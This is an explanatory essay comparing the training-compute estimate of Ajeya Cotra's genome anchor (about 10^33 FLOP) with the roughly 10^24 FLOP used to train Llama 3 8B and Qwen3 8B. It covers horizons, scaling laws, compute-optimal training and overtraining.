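# Training compute of genome-sized language models compared with the genome anchor's estimate

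## The two numbers and the terms needed to compare them

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her six methods, the genome anchor, uses the size of the human genome as a guide to the size of the model and gives a central estimate of about 10^33 arithmetic operations. AI companies have since trained many language models of very roughly genome size. Training Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024) and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B (2025) took about 10^24 operations each. The question is why the two figures differ by nine to ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) when the networks are similar in size, and what, if anything, we can learn about the estimate from that gap.

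The 10^24 figure counts computation that computers actually did. The 10^33 figure is the median of Cotra's wide probability distribution over the computation needed to train a model that nobody had built, using the methods available in 2020. That model would also do far more computation per parameter, or adjustable number, than a language model does. Comparing the two figures therefore requires some standard machine learning terms and some of Cotra's own.

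### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which start out random. For each training example, a computer runs the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a summary of Cotra's work for lay readers, describes a network that learns to tell dogs from cats by working through a million labelled photographs.

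A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. The "8B" in the two models' names stands for about 8 billion parameters, and the developers trained each model on trillions of tokens.

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and researchers use it as the unit of computation. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a machine's speed. Training compute is the total FLOP used in a model's training run. It does not depend on how fast the machines are, since a slower computer could do the same work over a longer time. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, at about 10^23 FLOP. Cotra estimated, somewhat optimistically by her own account, that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP that year. At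 this price, 10^24 FLOP costs 10 million dollars and 10^33 FLOP costs ten quadrillion dollars, more than a century of world economic output, so nobody could have tested the larger number with an actual training run.

### What Cotra set out to estimate

Cotra's target was a "transformative model", which the research organisation Epoch AI, in a 2022 summary of her work, defines as a single trained model such that running many copies of it would change the course of the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She also defines the term by economic growth. A transformative model trained in 2020 would have had to speed up growth about tenfold, so that the world economy doubled by around 2024. She pictures a model that could either replace workers across a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of science and engineering. No language model with 8 billion parameters is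 close to having these capabilities or effects.

Cotra split the forecast into two steps. She first estimated how much training compute a transformative model would need if developers had to build it with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, plus a few years of effort. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much, by projecting better algorithms, cheaper computation and larger budgets. Together, the steps gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. The figure of 10^33 FLOP comes from the first step alone. She expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every two or three years after 2020, so comparing the figure with models from 2024 and 2025 sets a requirement for 2020 algorithms against models trained with later ones.

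Researchers count computation partly because it has a unit, unlike better ideas. Epoch AI adds the historical reason that the compute developers put into training had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while one well-known measure of algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. To estimate how much computation general intelligence would require, Cotra turned to the human brain, the one known proof that such intelligence is possible, and looked for ways to estimate how much computation had gone into making it. She called these reference points biological anchors.

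When Cotra invited comments on her draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the particular numbers as "very much in flux" and noted that the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

### Subjective seconds and effective horizons

A brain runs at a fixed speed, but developers can run a network as fast as their hardware allows, so Cotra compared the two by computation per unit of experience. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second, which for reading is about three or four words. A person needs roughly eight hours to read a 100,000-word novel, so a language model that processes it in a minute has still had about eight subjective hours of reading. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens, had about 3,000 subjective years of reading by this measure.

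Cotra uses this unit to measure how much computation a model does for each second's worth of experience, regardless of how fast the hardware is. Her central guess for a transformative model is 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central guess for the human brain.

Cotra uses "effective horizon length" to mean the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an analysis by a researcher at Epoch AI, gives two examples. A person balancing a pole on one hand finds out within a second whether a movement helped, while a person running a company may wait months or years to learn whether a decision was sound.

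The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. A game of Dota 2, a team strategy game, takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota program reached strong play with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its quick combat skill made up for weaker long-range strategy. Karnofsky similarly argues that a model that has learned to add a good next sentence to a half-finished essay can write a whole essay by repeating that step, and may never need feedback on complete essays.

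In Cotra's method, training compute is proportional to the effective horizon, because the network needs a certain number of data points and each one is a stretch of experience as long as the horizon. Moving from a horizon of one subjective second to one subjective year therefore multiplies the compute by about thirty million. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty in the anchors built on neural networks, and considered everything from one second to several years plausible. For the genome anchor she used a range of 1 to 32 subjective years, with an average of about 5, because natural selection provides feedback on a genome only after about a generation.

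### The six anchors

Cotra gave each anchor a median compute requirement and a weight, which is the probability that the anchor best describes what a transformative model would need. The three neural network anchors differ only in the horizon. In the table, "brain-scale computation" means the 10^16 FLOP per subjective second above.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
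|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to about age 32, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-scale computation, about 3 × 10^14 parameters, horizon around 32 subjective seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, horizon around 5 subjective years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
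| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, but around 9 subjective hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, but around 1 subjective year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that a transformative model would need more compute than any of the anchors suggests.

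In the table, the genome anchor and the long-horizon neural network anchor have the same computation per subjective second and a horizon of a year or more. They differ mainly in parameter count, which is about 400,000 times smaller for the genome anchor. This lowers the median from 10^38 to 3 × 10^33. Within Cotra's scheme, a reader who doubts that a genome-sized network could be transformative can use the long-horizon anchor, which requires much more compute.

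Summaries of Cotra's work differ in the medians they report. Epoch AI gives 10^32 and 10^37 for the short and long horizons, while Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) rounds the three neural network figures to 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36. For the genome anchor, both give 10^33, which is close to Cotra's 3 × 10^33. A 10^24 FLOP training run is nine orders of magnitude below the rounded figure and nine and a half below Cotra's.

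The number 10^24 also appears in Cotra's report as the starting point of the lifetime anchor. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it performs about 10^24 FLOP in the billion seconds it takes to reach age 32. Training an 8-billion-parameter language model takes about the same amount of compute, but this is a coincidence and gives no reason to think that such a model has had a human's education. Cotra set the lifetime median three orders of magnitude above this starting point, then raised it to 10^28 FLOP after lowering the probability she gave to amounts of compute that companies could already afford. She argued that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model by then, or at least one with a massive economic effect.

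### How a genome becomes a parameter count

Human DNA is a sequence of about 3 billion base pairs, counting one copy of each chromosome. Each position holds one of four letters (G, C, A or T), which takes two bits to record, so the whole sequence takes about 6 billion bits. At eight bits per byte, that is 750 million bytes (750 megabytes), the 7.5 × 10^8 in the table. Cotra took this figure from Wikipedia and regarded it as fairly secure, certainly more so than any estimate of the brain's computation.

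The genome's size measures the space needed to write down the whole sequence, regardless of how much of it is involved in building a brain. Alexander complains in Astral Codex Ten that most of the genome serves other purposes, such as making proteins for the kidneys, and that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times the size of the human one. Cotra concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that a more careful treatment would consider what fraction of the genome bears on brain development and how human-designed architectures compare with it.

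She uses the genome because natural selection searched through short genomes that code for large brains, a far smaller space than all possible large brains, and human researchers might be able to do something similar. On this view, the thing to be learned is the compact recipe for a large brain, and the size of that recipe sets the amount of training data.

The step from "about as much information as the genome" to "one parameter for each byte" has much weaker support. Cotra offers no argument that a byte and a parameter carry the same amount of information. She centred the parameter count on 7.5 × 10^8 "for simplicity", and did not try to work out whether it should be higher or lower. Other conversions are just as natural. One parameter per bit would give 6 billion parameters, close to the size of Llama 3 8B. Developers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits, so matching the genome's storage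 space would give 375 million. The choice of unit can therefore change the count by a factor of 16, even without considering which parts of the genome matter.

### How loose "genome-sized" is

A model like Llama 3 8B has eight billion parameters, about eleven times 7.5 × 10^8, so it is genome-sized only in a loose sense. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 with about 1.5 billion parameters, is closer.

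Cotra allowed about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side of the central value, far more than this factor-of-eleven mismatch. Her range runs from fewer than a million parameters to about 750 billion. It includes both an 8-billion-parameter model and GPT-3, which has more than 100 billion, so the label "genome-sized" doesn't narrow down a model's size much. The label is more useful for distinguishing these models from the neural network anchors, whose central figure of 3 × 10^14 parameters is nearly 40,000 times the size of Llama 3 8B. A factor of eleven is small compared with that gap.

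Adjusting for the elevenfold difference in parameter count slightly widens the gap between the two compute figures. Cotra assumed that the number of data points grows roughly as the 0.8th power of the number of parameters. Replacing the genome anchor's 750 million parameters with 8 billion, with everything else unchanged, therefore raises its estimate about sevenfold, from 3 × 10^33 to 2 × 10^34 FLOP.

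## How the report reached about 10^33 FLOP

Cotra used one formula for the genome anchor and for the three neural network anchors:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F × H is the computation the model does per data point, where F is its computation per subjective second and H is the effective horizon in subjective seconds. K × P^α is the number of data points needed for training, where P is the number of parameters and K and α are constants that describe how the data requirement grows with network size.

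She illustrates the formula with a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. People need several hours to get good at a new game, so she sets H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guesses that the model would need at least 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, which is between a bee's brain and a mouse's. Each data point then takes 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 6.5 × 10^10 data points, and the whole run takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 200 million dollars at her 2020 price. Her written calculation mistakenly uses 10^11 as the parameter count, which would give about 4 × 10^26 FLOP and a price of 4 billion dollars. The total she reports matches 3 × 10^9 parameters.

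### Computation per subjective second

Cotra used 10^16 FLOP for F, ten times her central estimate for the brain, which draws on a 2020 review of the neuroscience by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each passes a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), a set of rough calculations that builds on Cotra's report, takes from Carlsmith a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP for one second of brain activity. Training compute is proportional to F, so all four orders of magnitude in that range carry over to the final answer.

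The extra factor of ten allows for the architectures of 2020 being less efficient than the brain. Paul Christiano, one of the foundation's technical advisors, had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. The technologies typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra thought that a brain's computation per second was more like energy use than manufacturing cost, and her factor of ten is the low end of Christiano's range for energy.

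### Parameters

The genome anchor differs from the neural network anchors in its value of P. For the neural network anchors, Cotra estimated that each parameter in an ordinary network running at human speed performs about 30 operations per second, and she divided F by that number to get 3 × 10^14 parameters. For the genome anchor she kept F at 10^16 but set P to 7.5 × 10^8, so each parameter has to take part in about 13 million operations per subjective second.

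If the brain estimate is ten times too low, correcting it raises the genome anchor's total training compute only tenfold, because the genome fixes the parameter count P. The same correction raises the total about a hundredfold in the neural network anchors, where a model that does ten times as much computation also has ten times as many parameters and needs more data to train.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* gives a biological reason to think that a model many orders of magnitude smaller than the brain might perform as well. A genome of 7.5 × 10^8 bytes has far too little room to record a separate setting for each of 10^14 synapses, so evolution can't have tuned them one by one. The same passage also gives a reason to think a model may need more parameters. Every extra neuron adds to a brain's weight and calorie needs, but a long evolutionary history adds to neither, so evolution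 may have gotten more performance out of each neuron than a normal training run gets out of each parameter. The estimate follows this second argument and uses a deliberately cautious range of 10^12 to 10^16 parameters.

The formula scales training compute with P^0.8, so Cotra's uncertainty of three orders of magnitude either way in the parameter count becomes about 2.4 orders of magnitude either way in training compute.

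### The horizon

In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, AI Futures Project traces the discussion of horizons in AI back to Cotra's report, the earliest discussion it knows of. Researchers now also use "horizon" for the length of task that an AI system can complete, which is a different quantity from H.

Cotra's argument for a long horizon begins with how slowly neural networks learn through stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the procedure developers use to adjust their parameters. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, played for 400,000 subjective years, while a professional human player practises for a few years. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, since it would otherwise be a poor substitute for workers who learn on the job or scientists who have to absorb new ideas. SGD had been in use for decades without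 becoming dramatically more efficient, so she doubted that researchers would write such an efficient learning algorithm by hand. She expected them to rely on meta-learning instead, in which SGD searches for a network that has its own, better way of learning.

To tell whether a small change has made a network a better learner, developers have to let it learn something and check how well it learned. If the skill takes a person months to acquire, the test takes subjective months. The same delay applied as animals evolved to learn better over hundreds of millions of generations. Generations lasted several months or years over the relevant period, and Cotra took that length as a "naive" default for H.

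For the genome anchor, she gives H a log-uniform distribution from 1 to 32 subjective years (3 × 10^7 to 10^9 seconds), so H is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 years as between 10 and 20. The upper end is longer than a person in ancestral conditions needed to grow up and have children. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 1.7 × 10^8 seconds, or five and a half years, which is what she means by an average of about 5 years. An ordinary average would be nearly 9 years, but the logarithmic midpoint is the right number for estimating a median because the formula multiplies its inputs.

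The neural network anchors come in short-, medium- and long-horizon versions, but the genome anchor has only a long-horizon one. Epoch AI explains that the anchor assumes a training process with the same structure as evolution, although SGD would search more efficiently. Feedback on a genome is sparse, so a short horizon would make little sense.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* gives some theoretical support for making compute proportional to H. In reinforcement learning (training by reward), a longer horizon makes the signal for each adjustment noisier, and averaging out the noise takes proportionally more samples. But the paper also notes that developers rarely train directly on the long task. They can do most of the training on short tasks and then add a small amount of long-horizon practice, and the formula overestimates the compute for such a run. The paper suggests splitting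 training into phases, each with its own horizon, but the author had not tested that approach. It adds that someone learning to run a company probably gets much of the useful feedback in far less time than months or years.

I would expect this to matter more for the genome anchor than for the others, because its horizon is the longest of all.

### The number of data points

The remaining term, K × P^α, has the least to do with biology. Cotra took it from the way existing networks behave as they grow. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* derives a formula of the same shape from an equation that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted to language models at OpenAI in 2020. In simplified notation, a model with P parameters that trains on D data points has an error of about

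error = [ (A/P)^α + B/D ]^c

where A, B, c and α are constants that come from experiments. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as it sees more data. Training costs roughly P × D, so a developer with a fixed budget can double the data only by halving the model. The error is lowest when neither trade helps any more. Setting the derivative to zero gives

D = (B / (α × A^α)) × P^α

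which is Cotra's K × P^α, with K standing for everything in front of P. The exponent α says how much faster the error falls with more data than with more parameters, or the reverse, and the constant K depends heavily on the task. The 2021 calculations use a range of 0.5 to 1 for α, and Cotra's 0.8 is inside it.

Some evidence suggests that the power law holds outside language. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports that in reinforcement learning experiments, compute requirements also grow as a power of model size, with a similar exponent, but the multiplier can vary a lot between environments. So the shape of Cotra's formula has more support than any particular value of K.

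Measured values of the exponent α vary widely. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* attributes this partly to flawed experiments and regards DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla language model as the most careful measurement at scale. That work found an exponent of 1, meaning that data should grow in proportion to parameters.

The choice between an exponent of 0.8 and 1 makes little difference to the genome anchor. Cotra noted that the anchor's parameter count is close to that of networks that already existed, so the estimate requires less extrapolation. GPT-3 has 1.75 × 10^11 parameters and was trained on 3 × 10^11 tokens. Scaling down from there to 7.5 × 10^8 parameters gives about 3.8 × 10^9 data points with an exponent of 0.8 and about 1.3 × 10^9 with an exponent of 1. Changing the exponent from 0.8 to 1, the better measurement, therefore lowers the estimate about threefold. For the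 neural network anchors, which scale up from GPT-3 to 3 × 10^14 parameters, the same change raises the estimate more than fourfold.

### Working out the total

The simplest version of the sum uses one data point per parameter, a shortcut that Cotra herself uses in a side calculation:

10^16 FLOP per subjective second × 1.7 × 10^8 subjective seconds × 7.5 × 10^8 data points ≈ 1.3 × 10^33 FLOP

Her stated median is about 3 × 10^33, and Epoch AI gives about 10^33. F, H and P are the same in every case, so the estimates differ only in the number of data points. The table below lists the number of data points each total implies.

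| Basis | Data points | Data points per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reported by Epoch AI | 6 × 10^8 | 0.8 | 10^33 |
| One data point per parameter | 7.5 × 10^8 | 1 | 1.3 × 10^33 |
| Cotra's median | 1.8 × 10^9 | 2.3 | 3 × 10^33 |
| GPT-3's data, scaled down with α = 0.8 | 3.8 × 10^9 | 5 | 6.5 × 10^33 |
| K = 1,700, from the video game example | 2.1 × 10^10 | 29 | 3.6 × 10^34 |

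The first four rows lie within a factor of seven of each other, which is very close for this method. Cotra's median and Epoch AI's differ by about half an order of magnitude, which may be due to rounding. The effect of rounding is easier to see in two of the neural network anchors, where their figures also differ. The short, medium and long horizons are spaced exactly a thousandfold apart, so their medians should be too. Both sources give 3 × 10^34 for the medium horizon, which implies about 3 × 10^31 for the short one and 3 × 10^37 for the long one. Cotra gives 10^31 and 10^38, and Epoch AI gives 10^32 and 10^37, all about half an order of magnitude from the implied values.

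The last row is harder to reconcile with the rest, because a K of 1,700 gives a total twelve times Cotra's median for the genome anchor and about seven times her medium-horizon median. With α at 0.8, those two medians imply K values of roughly 140 and 250 respectively, and GPT-3's figures imply about 300. Cotra treated K and α as probability distributions, so no single value has to reproduce every median exactly, but 1,700 can't be near the middle of the distribution that produced these results. With a K of 140, her video game model would have cost about $20 million to train rather than $200 million.

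Cotra's figure of 3 × 10^33 FLOP is the best one to compare with the language models' training compute, because it comes from her full model, while the other rows give shortcut estimates or secondhand figures.

The figure of about 10^33 FLOP is a median, so Cotra thought that, if the genome anchor was the right guide, the true requirement was equally likely to be above or below it. She sampled F, H, P, K and α from their distributions and combined them, which produced a spread of many orders of magnitude. The genome anchor's spread is narrower than those of the neural network anchors, mainly because the size of the genome is known while the brain's computation is very uncertain. She later discounted low amounts of compute, but this removed less than 5% of the anchor's probability.

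### Two interpretations of the anchor

Cotra offers two interpretations of the genome anchor, and they describe very different machines.

In the compact-architecture interpretation, researchers with 2020 methods and two to five years of effort could design a transformative model with only about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. Cotra was "quite skeptical" of this, mainly because each parameter would have to be used in over a million times as much computation as in an ordinary network, and nobody knew how to build such a model.

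In the training-data interpretation, the model is an ordinary neural network with an ordinary number of parameters, and the genome is used only to estimate how much of its training has to involve long horizons. Most tasks mix skills that give feedback at different speeds. Cotra's example is a simulated creature that has to learn to control a complicated body and then walk left for 10,000 steps to get its only reward. Learning to move is difficult, but feedback on it can come quickly. Choosing the direction has a horizon of 10,000 steps, but "keep going left" is simple enough to learn from a few examples. The effective horizon of the whole problem could then be much closer to 1 step than to 10,000. Cotra suggests that the small size of the genome may similarly be a hint that there is fairly little to learn over horizons of several years.

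Rough arithmetic shows how this leads to the same total. Cotra's medium-horizon median implies that a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 10^14 data points. Suppose that 1.8 × 10^9 of these, or about one in 50,000, have to be five and a half years long, and that the rest have the short-horizon anchor's typical length of 32 seconds. The long ones take 3 × 10^33 FLOP and the rest take about 3 × 10^31, so the long ones account for 99% of the total. The average horizon over all the data is a little under an hour, which is why the genome anchor's median falls between those of the short-horizon and medium-horizon neural network anchors.

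The result depends on how quickly long examples become rare, which there was no agreed way to estimate. Cotra describes a simple model in which a fraction q of the data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of what is left goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. The effective horizon is 4.4 subjective years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. She had heard other researchers argue that predicting what comes next would account for nearly all the training compute, which would make long horizons almost irrelevant. She began with the intuition that long-horizon training would dominate and ended up very uncertain.

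She found the training-data interpretation more compelling but was still "somewhat skeptical on net", partly because a side calculation using the mouse genome suggested that models should already have been better at learning new skills. She also did not think the genome was a much better guide to the share of long-horizon data than the alternatives.

### The weight on the anchor

Cotra's 10% weight for the genome anchor, which Epoch AI also reports, brought the total for her three cheapest hypotheses to about 35%.

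She did not divide the 10% between the two interpretations, but in explaining the weight she called it unlikely that researchers could quickly find a genome-like architecture and found the anchor "somewhat plausible" as a way to think about training data. Most of the 10% therefore seems to apply to a network with hundreds of trillions of parameters rather than a genome-sized one.

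## What it took to train Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B

The training compute of a language model is much easier to work out than the genome anchor's requirement. It depends almost entirely on the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens it processed during pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token. Developers often publish both numbers. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens, and then by six, gives the training compute in FLOP.

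### Six FLOP per parameter per token

Nearly all of a language model's parameters are in large grids of numbers called matrices. In the forward pass, when a computer runs the network on a token, it multiplies each of these parameters by a number from the layer below and adds the product to a running total. This takes 2 FLOP per parameter.

Training also needs a backward pass, in which the computer works from the error at the output back towards the input. At each matrix, it calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed, and uses this to adjust the parameters. It also calculates how the error would change if the numbers entering the matrix changed, which it needs for the layer below. Each calculation takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token and the two passes together take 6. Adjusting the parameters adds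 almost nothing, because the computer does it only once per batch, and a batch for Llama 3 70B held about 4 million tokens.

*Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* (2025), a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, applies the rule to Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. Training takes 6 × 70 billion = 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 15 trillion tokens.

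The rule is an approximation, and its error can be estimated from the published dimensions of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, stores each token as 4,096 numbers, and trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The rule leaves out part of attention, the step in which every layer compares each token with the earlier ones in the sequence, because that part involves no parameters. This adds about 6 × 10^9 FLOP per token, or 13% of the rule's figure, and twice that if the hardware also computes the comparisons with later tokens, which the model has to ignore. On the other hand, the rule overcounts by about 7% because about half a billion of the parameters form a table for converting tokens into numbers, and the computer looks up a row of this table instead of multiplying by all of it. The rule is therefore probably within 20% of the true count, which is far more precise than a comparison across nine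 orders of magnitude needs.

### The two training runs

Adding up the sizes of the matrices in Llama 3 8B gives 8.0 billion parameters. Alibaba states Qwen3 8B's parameter count only as 8 billion. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small language models, lists Qwen3 8B as taking up 16.4 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, which implies 8.2 billion parameters.

Meta (2024) reported that it trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens of publicly available text, seven times as many as it used for Llama 2. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, a series of eight models from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that all eight were trained on the whole corpus, in the same three stages: over 30 trillion tokens of general text, about 5 trillion tokens with more science, mathematics and code, and then hundreds of billions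 of tokens of long documents.

The training compute is then:

Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8.0 × 10^9 parameters × 15 × 10^12 tokens = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Qwen3 8B: 6 × 8.2 × 10^9 parameters × 36 × 10^12 tokens = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Cotra's median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP for the genome anchor is about 4 billion times the training compute of Llama 3 8B (9.6 orders of magnitude) and 1.7 billion times that of Qwen3 8B (9.2 orders of magnitude).

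Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B both took more compute to train than GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP and has more than twenty times as many parameters as either. Qwen3 8B took almost six times as much compute as GPT-3.

### Checking the figures against hardware

A second way to estimate the compute is to multiply the GPU-hours, the total running time of the chips used for training, by a GPU's top speed. This gives the most computation the chips could have done. Real training runs reach only a fraction of that, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

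Meta's model card for Llama 3 8B reports that training took 1.3 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the number format commonly used for training, so the chips could have done at most 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The rule's 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP is 16% of that maximum. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that developers reach 15% to 35% of top speed in pre-training on a closely related chip, which would put Llama 3 8B between 7 × 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

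The rule's figure is at the bottom of that range. Meta's most efficient setup reached over 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip, about 40% of the maximum, and 1.3 million hours at that speed would be 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The model card gives 6.4 million GPU-hours for Llama 3 70B, which implies 28% of the maximum speed, so training the smaller model seems to have used the chips less efficiently. The GPU-hours may also include some work outside the main run. Even if the 8B run had matched Meta's best speed throughout, the rule's figure would be too low by a factor of only 2.6.

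Training Llama 3 8B cost between $2 million and $4 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assumed for a similar chip.

*Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, compares the rule's estimate with Meta's own figure for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Both are 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Aleph Alpha reported 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP for its 7-billion-parameter Pharia model, about a third more than the rule predicts. The largest mismatch in the table is for CodeFuse-13B, a programming model from Ant Group, where the hardware estimate is four times the rule's. A note in the table suggests that Ant Group may have passed its data through the model several times. The rule needs the total number of tokens processed, counting repeats.

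The same table lists several models about the size of Llama 3 8B. LG's EXAONE 3.5 7.8B took 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 9 trillion tokens, Google's Gemma 2 9B took 4.3 × 10^23 for 8 trillion, and Google's earlier Gemma 7B, which has 8.5 billion parameters despite its name, took 3.1 × 10^23 for 6 trillion. About 10^24 FLOP is a fair round number for models of this size, but slightly high for most of them.

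### Compute-optimal training

Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B are both very far from compute-optimal, the split of a compute budget between parameters and training tokens that gives the lowest error.

The standard result is DeepMind's finding that training data should grow in proportion to parameters. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. To test the finding, it trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion and was trained on four times the data. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and two other large models on a wide range of tasks.

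The optimal ratio follows from the equation that DeepMind fitted to its results. For a model with P parameters and D training tokens, the error is about

error = E + A / P^a + B / D^b

where E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A, B, a and b are constants. (These are different constants from the ones in the OpenAI equation above, which has a similar form.) Minimising the error for a fixed budget, as before, gives

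a × A / P^a = b × B / D^b

The measured exponents a and b are nearly equal. If they were exactly equal, the equation would simplify to D / P = (B/A)^(1/a), which doesn't depend on the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that a B of about 2.85 times A and an exponent of about 0.35 give the usually quoted ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares other models by training tokens per parameter. Chinchilla has exactly 20, with 1.4 trillion tokens for 70 billion parameters, while GPT-3 and Gopher have between 1 and 2. The developers of GPT-3 and Gopher were following Kaplan and colleagues, who in 2020 recommended larger models and less data because they extrapolated from the early part of training runs. Cerebras, a chip company, also found that about 20 was close to optimal in experiments on a different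 collection of text, according to *Cerebras-GPT* (2023).

### Why developers overtrain small models

Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter and Qwen3 8B on about 4,400, roughly 90 and 220 times the compute-optimal ratio of 20. Meta put the optimum for an 8-billion-parameter model at around 200 billion tokens, slightly more than that ratio gives. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, observed that Meta had trained on 75 times those 200 billion tokens, as Willison reported in *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*.

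Training a small model far past the compute-optimal point is called overtraining. The table below shows what else Meta could have done with the same compute. The first three rows follow from 6 FLOP per parameter per token and 20 training tokens per parameter, and the last also uses DeepMind's equation with the constants above.

| Option | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP to run on one token |
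|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B as Meta trained it | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^10 |
| Compute-optimal, same budget | 77 billion | 1.5 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^11 |
| Compute-optimal, same size | 8 billion | 160 billion | 7.7 × 10^21 | 1.6 × 10^10 |
| Compute-optimal, same error as Llama 3 8B | 34 billion | 0.7 trillion | 1.4 × 10^23 | 6.8 × 10^10 |

The 77 billion figure comes from solving 6 × P × 20P = 7.2 × 10^23 for P, the number of parameters. This is close to Chinchilla's 70 billion, so Meta used slightly more compute to train its 8-billion-parameter model than DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, which is almost nine times as large.

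The last row shows how much extra compute overtraining took. If DeepMind's equation still holds at this much compute, a 34-billion-parameter model could have reached the same error with a fifth of the training compute. This figure is rough because DeepMind's 400 runs all used much less compute than Llama 3 8B. Meta also said, without giving numbers, that larger models can match its small ones with less training compute, but that developers generally prefer small models because they are much cheaper to run.

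Running a model takes only the forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the 34-billion-parameter model would need about four times as much compute per token as Llama 3 8B. Using the smaller model would save as much compute as the extra 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP that Meta spent on training after about 11 trillion tokens, which is less text than the model processed in training. A popular downloadable model may well process more than that. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar aim, which is for the overtrained models to perform better than compute-optimal ones that take the same compute to run.

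Meta reported that its 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models both kept improving "log-linearly" up to 15 trillion tokens, meaning that each doubling of the data added about the same amount to performance. Going from 200 billion tokens to 15 trillion is a little over six doublings, but Meta did not say how much each doubling added. Llama 3 8B scored 66.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 45.7% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Meta had also improved the quality of its data, so the gain can't be attributed to the extra tokens alone.

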